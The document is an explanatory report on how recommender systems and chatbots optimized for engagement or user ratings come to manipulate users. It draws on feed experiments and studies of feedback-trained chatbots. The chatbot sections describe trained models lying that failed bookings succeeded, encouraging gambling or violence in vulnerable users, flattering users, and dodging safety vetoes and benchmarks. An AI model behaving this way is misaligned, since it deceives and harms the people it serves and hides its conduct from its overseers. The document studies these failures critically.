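Here r₀ is today's engagement, for instance in minutes watched, r₁ is tomorrow's, and so on. Each day's engagement depends on that day's post and on the user's mood, which depends on earlier posts. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future engagement counts. If γ is 0, only today's engagement counts, and if it is 0.9, a minute tomorrow counts as nine-tenths of a minute today.

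The total time users spend does not record how they came to be in a given mood, so 20 minutes from someone who has discovered a love of birdwatching counts the same as 20 minutes from someone too worried to sleep.

### A feed with two kinds of post

Suppose a feed shows one post a day and can choose between a calm one and an alarming one.

| Post | Minutes from a calm user | Minutes from an agitated user | User's mood the next day |
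|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10 | 6 | Calm |
| Alarming | 8 | 20 | Agitated |

The user starts calm and would watch for 10 minutes if shown a calm post, or 8 if shown an alarming one. A system that plans only one day ahead shows the calm post. The user is still calm the next day, so the system makes the same choice, and the total after five days is 50 minutes. A system that plans for all five days shows an alarming post first. The user watches for two minutes less on the first day, but is then agitated and watches for 20 minutes on each of the other four, for a total of 88 minutes.

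This result requires very little foresight. Over two days, agitating the user yields 28 minutes and keeping them calm yields 20. If the feed runs indefinitely, keeping the user calm yields a discounted total of 10/(1 − γ) minutes, and agitating them yields 8 + 20γ/(1 − γ). The second total is larger whenever γ is above one-sixth, so even a system that weights tomorrow's minutes at a fifth of today's would agitate the user.

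The short-sighted system can also do harm. If a user arrives already agitated, it shows an alarming post because that keeps them for 20 minutes rather than 6, and it makes the same choice every day after that. Suppose one calm user in twenty becomes agitated each day for a reason unrelated to the feed, such as a bad day at work. Because the feed never calms them down, nearly four in five users are agitated after 30 days.

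With different numbers, the same objective would favour calming people. If calm posts held a calm user for 20 minutes a day and an agitated user for 8, while alarming posts held an agitated user for 10, a system that planned ahead would show the agitated user calm posts, losing two minutes today to get 20 minutes a day afterwards. The short-sighted system would keep showing alarming posts. The problem is therefore the objective rather than planning itself, because the objective can favour either mood, depending on which produces more viewing.

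### When the system changes the person who judges it

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe the problem more generally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes them at first, so he scores the first showing −100. But that showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one 100. A system that maximizes the total of the scores Bob gives at the time will convert him if it plans over more than two steps. Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement maximize a similar total, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

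One alternative is to score everything by what Bob wanted at the start. This protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, but if he already believes them, the system will keep supplying them. The paper compares eight ways of deciding which version of a person counts. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is the best action in many settings.

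Shortening the planning horizon only partly helps. The 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues on manipulation points out that a recommender can't get anyone addicted in a single step, so a longer horizon gives it more room to do harm. But the 2024 paper warns that a shorter horizon can create other incentives for influence. Designers can also penalise preference shift, meaning changes the system causes in what a user wants. This approach is covered later, among the safeguards.

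Dean and Morgenstern's model shows how easy it may be to shift preferences. They assume that people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike, in proportion to how strongly they feel. Suppose someone's liking for a topic starts at 0.2, where 1 is the maximum, and the model's sensitivity setting is 0.1. After 30 clips on the topic, their liking reaches 0.96. A system can therefore earn excellent ratings by repeating almost anything the user mildly likes. The model leaves out boredom, which would weaken this effect.

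Evans and Kasirzadeh obtained a more worrying result in a simulation that Sparr (2022) summarises in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*. They assumed that people become more polarised after seeing opposing political views, as an earlier experiment on social media had found. A simple recommender learned to exploit this. Like the two-post example, these models assume that content changes people and show what training would then do. They don't measure how much real feeds change people, which the feed experiments in the next section address.

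Companies do train feeds in this way. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes Kuaishou's fully deployed video recommender, which learns by reinforcement from users' reactions. In a live test, this training raised watch time by 0.61% and time spent in the app by 0.30%. Those figures don't show that the system plans days ahead or agitates anyone. The report argues that user feedback directly reflects real preferences and so reduces the risk of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well in ways the designers did not want. The two-post example suggests otherwise, because the agitated user's 20 minutes are a genuine reaction, but the feed created the mood behind them.

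### How retraining can replace planning

Building only short-sighted systems may not be enough to avoid all this, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) explain in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when a system's outputs change the data it receives. For example, a news recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions, or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict. It may change what individual readers like, or it may change who stays, as when inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away.

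A learner that sees only the immediate result of each choice cannot discover the second route. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden. To find out what might reveal it, they tested population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. The method periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, then makes small random changes to settings such as how fast each one learns.

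In one of their tests, a program plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but loses a full point in the next. A program that learns only from the current round should therefore defect every time. Cooperating is like showing an alarming post to a calm user, since it gives up a little now to reach a higher-scoring state later. Ordinary learners almost always defected, but with population-based training and a large population they often cooperated, even though each still learned only from the current round.

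Selection between learners explains much of this, because it favours those that do well over a longer period. But cooperation also appeared when selection took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, and is already benefiting from that when selection happens. A simple learner with no selection also seems to have credited its current cooperation with the benefit of having cooperated earlier, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

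They then simulated a news site on which seeing an article always increases a reader's interest in its topic. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only in versions that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, which suggests that better systems may be more prone to it. Rotating learners between groups of users, so that no learner benefits from its own earlier influence, worked in the games but failed on the news site.

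A company makes a similar selection when it regularly retrains its feed and keeps the version that did best in a trial. Suppose it tests ten versions of the short-sighted feed for five days each, and one has a fault that makes it overestimate how much calm users like alarming posts. On the first day this version does worst, with 8 minutes per user compared with 10 for each of the others. By the end of the fifth day, users have spent a total of 88 minutes each on it, compared with 50 on each of the others, so the company adopts it even though none of the ten versions does any planning.

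### Chatbots trained on thumbs up and thumbs down

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) examines whether similar effects occur in chatbots. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained Meta model that behaved well in nearly all the initial tests. Although the model is far weaker than the chatbots of 2026, this remains the most detailed study of what this kind of training can do.

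In each round of training, the chatbot held a batch of conversations with a second language model, which played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. The researchers kept the best-rated and worst-rated conversations. They then applied Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which makes replies like those in the best-rated conversations more likely and replies like those in the worst-rated ones less likely, and started the next round with the updated chatbot. This method suits thumbs-up data because it needs only a good or bad label on each reply, whereas other methods need comparisons between two replies to the same message.

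The simulated users appeared in four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations.

| Setting | What happens | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user feels drawn to something harmful, such as gambling or violence, and likes replies that support it | To encourage the behaviour, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking help | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | To lie that the booking went through, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of it |
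| Advice on an action | The user is unsure about trying something harmful, and gives higher ratings after going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | The user's question reveals their views | To agree strongly, however extreme the views |

The harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model.

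The action-advice setting is most like the two-post feed, because the chatbot gains by changing what the user does before the later ratings come in. In therapy talk, the conversation lasted a single turn and the chatbot exploited an existing weakness. Williams and colleagues call all of this feedback gaming, and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person. They also tried training over as many as ten turns, but it was too unstable to produce more harm than training over one or two. The study therefore shows what happens when a system exploits imperfect feedback, but provides little evidence about long-range planning.

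#### Targeting two users in a hundred

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. This was least realistic for therapy talk, so the researchers repeated that setting with a mixed population in which as few as 2% of users did so. The chatbot received a short background note on each user, and the notes on these vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or over-dependent on it. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to give everyone else suitable advice. After training, the researchers gave it two users who differed only in their character traits, and it treated them in opposite ways. The targeting persisted when the notes no longer described the vulnerable users as gullible, so the chatbot could use other cues to tell the groups apart.

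#### Safeguards and tests that missed it

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. One was to add public datasets of human judgements about helpful and safe replies to the training material. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when such data made up three-quarters of the material.

The other was to have a different model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried a plain instruction to spot harm, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, vetoes stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but it learned instead to steer users away from booking, for example by questioning whether they really wanted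 to travel in such weather. This is probably harder to detect, since a traveller eventually finds out that a ticket doesn't exist but may never suspect the advice about the weather. In other settings, the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the veto model had let through.

Standard tests did not reveal much either. The team ran published benchmarks for toxicity and for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Even chatbots trained entirely on exploitable users often scored about the same as before training. When only 2% of users were exploitable, training made no difference to the scores. Adding the safety data improved some harmful chatbots' benchmark scores without fixing their behaviour in therapy conversations.

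The researchers also let one trained chatbot write out private reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, even in cases the researchers wrote to make that argument difficult. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence of intent. Still, the results suggest that a reviewer who relied on the chatbot's explanations would often be reassured.

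#### The objection that the users were simulated

A language model played all the users, and the researchers had set it up to reward bad behaviour in certain situations. They concede that its feedback doesn't represent real users in every setting, and that the advice setting in particular is unrealistic.

Williams and colleagues reply that the argument holds even if only a small minority of people give such feedback, and that there are ordinary reasons why some would. People like agreement, they rate a reply before its consequences arrive, and they can't see everything a chatbot does. Repeatedly deploying a harmful chatbot to collect real ratings would be expensive and ethically doubtful. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues with real people, in which models trained on human judgements became better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers were right.

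The reply is persuasive about booking errors, which no user could see. It is less persuasive about therapy talk, where the result depends on how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging their gambling. The experiment can't measure that, but it does show that even a very small number could matter.

### Training on real users' reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study at Meta, used the heart reactions that people can leave on the Meta AI chatbot's replies. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The team trained a model to predict which replies would receive one, then used its predictions as a third reward alongside helpfulness and safety.

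The team compared three versions of the chatbot in live use, with at least a million prompts each. Giving the heart reward a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in offline tests, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. When training optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began repeating sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often leave a heart when a conversation ends warmly. The heart predictor also sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, since users rarely reward a chatbot for refusing.

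This is good evidence that real reactions can change a chatbot's emotional tone. But a bubbly tone is very different from encouraging someone's addiction, and a count of hearts doesn't measure how people felt afterwards. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

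OpenAI had a more public failure with similar training. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions in ways the company had not intended.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

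OpenAI's tests failed much as Williams and colleagues' results would suggest. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the other results were positive. It later called that decision wrong. On Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

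*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company chose this version. The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidates and tested a handful on users. People preferred the replies of a candidate known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and too lavish with praise. If this account is right, both the ratings used in training and a selection between versions, much like the one Krueger and colleagues studied, favored the flattery.

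Users began complaining about the April update almost at once, so it was not very covert. Milder flattery had evidently lasted much longer. The version OpenAI restored had been in use since March, and chief executive Sam Altman later described it as too flattering as well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The April update was live for only a few days, so it can't account for most of them, and we can't tell from case reports how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

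OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring satisfaction by asking people weeks later whether the advice was good could help, but measuring it by how often they return could make matters worse, because a longer horizon is what rewarded agitation in the two-post example.

OpenAI still had a commercial reason to use user ratings after the rollback. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* reported that much of GPT-4o's popularity came from training on users' choices in head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Engineers kept relying on these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. Altman called for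 "better use of user signals" in a memo to staff that month, according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI had considered some users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users can set the warmth of the newer models themselves, which at least makes that part of the influence overt.

### What the 2026 studies add

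Many researchers have blamed sycophancy on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) supports part of that explanation. It measures how much biased judgements skew the reward towards agreement, and finds that this skew predicts which way a model's behaviour will change.

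But models are often sycophantic before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models at each step of training. After the models had learned from example answers, but before preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One model, OLMo 3, became much more likely to echo users' opinions in a later stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. The evidence on pretrained models conflicts. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an early finding of sycophancy in pretrained models did not replicate on OpenAI's models.

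These findings weaken the idea that human approval alone makes chatbots sycophantic. They don't contradict OpenAI's account of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, because Yang and colleagues studied models trained on published datasets, whereas that update added live ratings from ChatGPT users.

How strongly ratings favor validation seems to depend on where they come from. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked whether people prefer replies that validate them. They subtracted the share of comparisons won by the less validating reply from the share won by the more validating one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from paid crowdworkers, 8.6 in votes from real users of the open site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in a dataset designed to capture diverse values across five countries. Much of the preference was reasonable, since it was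 often strongest where the user was right. But when users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the gap on Chatbot Arena rose to 23.4 points, while in the five-country data it was slightly negative. A system trained on votes like Chatbot Arena's would learn to side with users who are mistaken about morals or relationships, when they most need an honest opinion.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a larger effect that requires no further training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A previous conversation with someone other than the user also raised inappropriate agreement, while a long stretch of neutral text lowered it slightly. OpenAI had said in 2025 that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

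## What feed experiments show about mood and belief

Several teams have altered real feeds to find out how much content changes people. In the best-known experiment, Facebook withheld some posts from the feeds of 689,003 people for one week in January 2012 to see whether this affected what they wrote themselves. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported that it did, but only very slightly.

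### The Facebook experiment

The company ran two experiments at once, one withholding friends' positive posts and the other withholding their negative posts. Whenever a participant opened the News Feed, the system left out each post of the relevant kind with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the participant's user ID. Omitted posts stayed on the friends' pages and could appear in the feed on another visit. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random.

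A program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) classed a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and as negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words. LIWC also measured the outcome, the percentage of positive and negative words in participants' own status updates.

| Posts withheld | Change in positive words | Change in negative words |
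|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 percentage points (d = 0.02) | +0.04 points (d = 0.001) |
| Negative | +0.06 points (d = 0.008) | −0.07 points (d = 0.02) |

The effect size, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people ordinarily vary. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, and the largest effect here was 0.02. About 620,000 of the participants posted during the week, writing roughly 200 words each on average. At that rate, a drop of 0.1 percentage points in the share of positive words means one fewer positive word per person every five weeks.

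Kramer and colleagues reply that small effects add up on a platform of Facebook's size. They estimate that even an effect size of d = 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. That may be right, but it doesn't show that anyone's mood changed noticeably. The average also doesn't show whether everyone changed slightly or a few people changed a lot.

The effect on how much people wrote may have mattered more to Facebook. People wrote 3.3% less when Facebook withheld positive posts from their feeds, but only 0.3% less when it withheld negative ones. Kramer and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging, and by this measure positive posts were more engaging than negative ones.

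### Why posted words are weak evidence of feeling

Nobody asked the participants how they felt, and word counts are a poor guide to mood. For example, a word-counting program can treat "not a good day" as positive because it contains "good". Kramer and colleagues cite earlier work linking LIWC's counts to self-reported and physiological measures of wellbeing, but such a rough measure is still weak evidence that a change of one word in a thousand reflects a change in mood.

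Even perfect word counts could not rule out tact as an explanation. Someone whose friends are posting bad news may decide not to mention a wonderful holiday, without feeling any sadder. Kramer and colleagues argue that people were not just copying their friends' words, because showing people fewer negative posts also led them to use more positive words. But tact would have the same effect, since people who see less bad news have less reason to hold back their own good news.

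### The dispute over consent

Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where two of the three authors worked at the time, decided that the project fell outside its ethics review because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. According to *Bit by Bit*'s section on *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected mainly that people had agreed only to the standard terms of service and that no third party had meaningfully reviewed the ethics.

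Relias Media's *Special Report* recounts that some critics called for a retraction and that the ethicist Michelle Meyer led a reply to them that July. The journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, published an *Editorial Expression of Concern* instead of retracting the paper. He accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, the US federal policy on research with human subjects. But he was concerned that its practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

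The claim of informed consent seems very weak. People who accept a general data policy don't learn from it that the company may hide their friends' good news to see whether they become gloomier. If the participants' words did reflect their feelings, this was covert emotional steering, though very mild. Noggle's point about the crowded subway applies here too, even though any feed has to leave some posts out and Facebook's ordinary ranking did so every day without asking anyone.

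### Rainy cities and shuffled tweets

Friends' posts can share a mood even if nobody influences anybody, because friends are often alike and live through the same events. In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) used rainfall to separate influence from these other causes without altering anyone's feed. They studied Facebook posts from the 100 most populous US cities over 1,180 days, again using LIWC. They estimated how much rain changed the mood of people's posts in a city, then checked whether the posts of their friends in dry cities changed in the same direction.

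A rainy day reduced positive posts by 1.19% and increased negative ones by 1.16%. Each additional positive post led to 1.75 more positive posts among the writer's friends, and each additional negative post led to 1.29 more negative ones. These figures are totals across all of a person's friends, so the effect on any one friend was much smaller. Future rain had no significant effect on today's posts, which supports the findings, and the results barely changed when the researchers allowed for posts about the weather.

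The method depends on rain in one city affecting friends elsewhere only through the emotions people express online. A cancelled visit or a gloomy phone call would break that assumption. The study is still decent evidence that emotional expression spreads between friends, but like the Facebook experiment, it measures words instead of feelings. It also doesn't test what a platform can do by changing the ranking.

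*Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (Ferrara and Yang, 2015) provides weaker evidence. Ferrara and Yang tracked 3,800 Twitter users for a week. For each tweet, they collected what the accounts that user followed had posted in the previous hour. Before a negative tweet, 21.63% of those posts were negative, compared with 17.29% in a baseline of posts drawn at random from all users' combined histories. Before a positive tweet, 38.94% were positive, compared with 34.44% in the baseline.

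Because the baseline mixes all users together, it removes any similarity between people and the accounts they follow. If gloomy people follow gloomy accounts, the same gap would appear without any contagion. Ferrara and Yang acknowledge this problem and also note that their sentiment software can't recognise sarcasm. In earlier tests on MySpace, the software was right about positive emotion only 60.6% of the time.

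### Asking people about their own feeds

Later researchers asked people directly about their emotions. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

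The differences below are in standard deviations, so readers can compare them roughly with d.

| Engagement ranking compared with newest first | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| How much readers wanted such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose also contained more hostility towards political opponents (0.24) and left readers feeling worse about those opponents (−0.17). Readers felt happier, angrier, sadder and more anxious, with the largest increase in anger. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, because platforms test whether their rankings keep users coming back.

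Earlier tests inside Twitter found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed, yet Milli's participants wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. This is some of the best evidence that a deployed system optimised for engagement selects content that agitates people and that they would rather not see. But the participants judged tweets one at a time in a survey, which probably made them more aware of their reactions than they would be while scrolling. The study also doesn't show whether the anger lasted.

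Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets each person said they wanted. It contained less anger and made readers happier, but it showed fewer tweets from political opponents. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want may therefore produce a calmer feed without making it fairer.

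### Moving hostile posts up and down

The clearest experiment on emotion and ranking took place on X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US election campaign. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, gave 1,256 people a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party or support for partisan violence. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week moved flagged posts down for some participants and added them higher up for others. Each group had its own control group.

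On a short survey that occasionally appeared in the feed, people rated how angry, sad, calm or excited they felt from 0 to 100. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported 5.05 points less anger and 3.68 points less sadness than their controls. Those who saw more hostile posts reported 5.13 points more anger and 4.38 points more sadness. Calm and excitement did not change significantly in either experiment.

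The researchers also measured *affective polarization*, or hostility towards people in the opposing party. The day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree "feeling thermometer", and people who had seen more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. These shifts are small, but they show that a week of changed ranking can affect an attitude as well as a passing emotion.

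Most participants (74.2%) said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. The 74.2% includes the control groups, who had nothing to notice, so it overstates how well the reordering was hidden. Even so, co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern University's news site that participants basically couldn't detect it. Although the participants had agreed to take part in a study, the result suggests a platform could raise or lower users' anger without their realising the ranking was responsible.

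The experiment found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. That weakens the simple explanation that feeds promote hostility because hostility gets more clicks. An engagement-based feed could still increase hostility by promoting politics in general, since about a third of the political posts in participants' feeds were hostile.

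### The 2020 election experiments

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on several much larger experiments around the 2020 US election and could not block publication. This time participants consented and could withdraw. The teams agreed to stop early if certain measures of participants' welfare changed much more than expected.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these experiments, which had 23,377 participants. For three months, Facebook moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the treated group's feeds. Such posts made up 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. Posts from sources on the other political side made up 27.9%, compared with 20.7%. None of the eight main measures of political attitudes changed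 detectably, including affective polarization, extremity and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranking on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed. People spent substantially less time on both platforms. They also saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers found no significant effect on polarization or political attitudes. Two further experiments in the project, one that reduced reshared posts and one that removed political advertisements, produced similar null results.

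### Turning the algorithm on

Working independently of X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) may have found part of the explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Most experiments had switched an algorithm off for people who already used it, but theirs also switched one on for people who didn't. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 US users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the study, 24% had been using the chronological feed.

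Among that 24%, turning the algorithm on shifted opinions about policies and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Those who were switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points more likely to express negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Turning the algorithm off for the other participants had no comparable effect. That group was about three times as large, so the null result probably wasn't due to a lack of data.

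The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and fewer from news organisations, and those who newly received it began following more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that these people's chronological feeds would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning an algorithm off may therefore achieve little, because people still follow the accounts it led them to.

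Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed differ from those who accept the default in ways that affect how they respond to the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other measured characteristics, and the result didn't change, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality.

This is good evidence that a deployed feed changed political opinions, but not that it did so through emotion. Affective polarization and self-reported wellbeing did not change, and nobody measured how participants felt while scrolling. People may simply have read more conservative arguments and found some of them convincing.

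### Six months of friendlier ranking

The longest of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested whether researchers could design better feeds than the platforms' own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed the feeds of people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer. The team compared five new ranking systems with the normal feeds in a sample of 9,386 people. Some systems promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion or reasoning, and others added news or replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties.

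Across all five systems, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they rated their own party less warmly. The fall in polarization was significant at the 5% level, but polarization was one of ten main outcomes, so the result could be partly due to chance, though the estimated effect was in the same direction for all five systems.

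Wellbeing did not change, but people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 standard deviations). The decline came mainly from the system that added news and another that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. A company can't assume that its existing ranking gets the most time from users, or that a less divisive one would greatly reduce that time.

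### Why the results differ

| Study | Change to the feed | Exposure | What shifted | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Engagement ranking against newest first | One survey session | Anger, feelings about opponents | Lasting attitudes not tested |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down or added | 7 days | Anger and sadness while scrolling, warmth towards opponents | Emotions recalled afterwards |
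| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer like-minded sources | 3 months | Content seen | Political attitudes |
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off | Up to 3 months | Content seen, time spent | Political attitudes |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on or off | 7 weeks | Opinions on current issues, only when turned on | Polarization, wellbeing |
| Stray and colleagues | Five friendlier rankings | 6 months | Polarization, slightly | Wellbeing |

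The timing of the questions explains some of the disagreement. The clearest emotional effects appeared when researchers asked people about their feelings as they read. In Piccardi's study, the same participants showed no significant change in emotion the day after the experiment. The anger may have faded quickly, but the later survey also differed in asking how often people had felt each emotion on social media over the past week. Someone could be a little angrier several times a day and still give the same answer.

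What the researchers changed matters at least as much. On Facebook, Nyhan and colleagues moved down all posts from like-minded sources, from baby photographs to political arguments. The average participant saw only about 1.2 fewer uncivil posts a day. In Piccardi's study, the extension moved down an average of 85 hostile posts a day, among people chosen because their feeds contained politics. Unsurprisingly, this had more effect on how people felt about their opponents. The Facebook study's sample was large enough to detect a change in affective polarization as small as 0.019 standard deviations, so a small sample doesn't explain the difference.

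Reducing hostile content may also have less effect than adding it. In Piccardi's study, adding about 11 hostile posts a day shifted warmth by roughly as much as moving 85 down the feed. The comparison is rough because many people would never have scrolled far enough to see all 85. But Nyhan and colleagues also suspect that effects may not be symmetrical. They reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, partly for ethical reasons. Research that mostly tests improvements to feeds could underestimate how much harm a worse feed would do.

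A chronological feed is also a poor approximation of a world without the algorithm, because it still includes accounts that the algorithm encouraged people to follow. It can change several things at once, as on Facebook, where it reduced incivility but increased political and untrustworthy content. The effects of these changes may have partly cancelled out.

Six months of friendlier ranking in Stray's study did not produce a larger shift than a single week in Piccardi's, although Stray's participants could still see their ordinary feeds on their phones. The studies also used different ranking methods, so comparing them can't show whether the effects of one method build up or fade over time.

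### A feed that responds to mood

None of the researchers' own ranking systems responded to a person's mood. People reported how angry they were through Piccardi's extension, but it did not use their answers to choose the next post. X's own algorithm does adapt to each user, so the studies by Milli and Gauthier tested an adaptive system as a whole. Those studies can't show whether the algorithm had learned to respond to mood, or whether doing so would strengthen its influence.

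A study could test whether adaptation itself affects mood by pairing participants. The first person in each pair would get a feed that adapts to their reactions, and the second would get the same posts in the same order. Only the first would see alarming posts at moments chosen to suit their mood, so if they became more agitated than the second, the adaptation would be the likely cause. The study would need informed consent and a rule for stopping early.

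These experiments also don't show whether changing someone's mood changes what they believe. Hostile posts on X made people angrier and colder towards the other party, but the posts could have caused each change separately. To test this, researchers would have to change mood with unrelated content, such as a sad film clip, and then measure how people respond to the same political argument.

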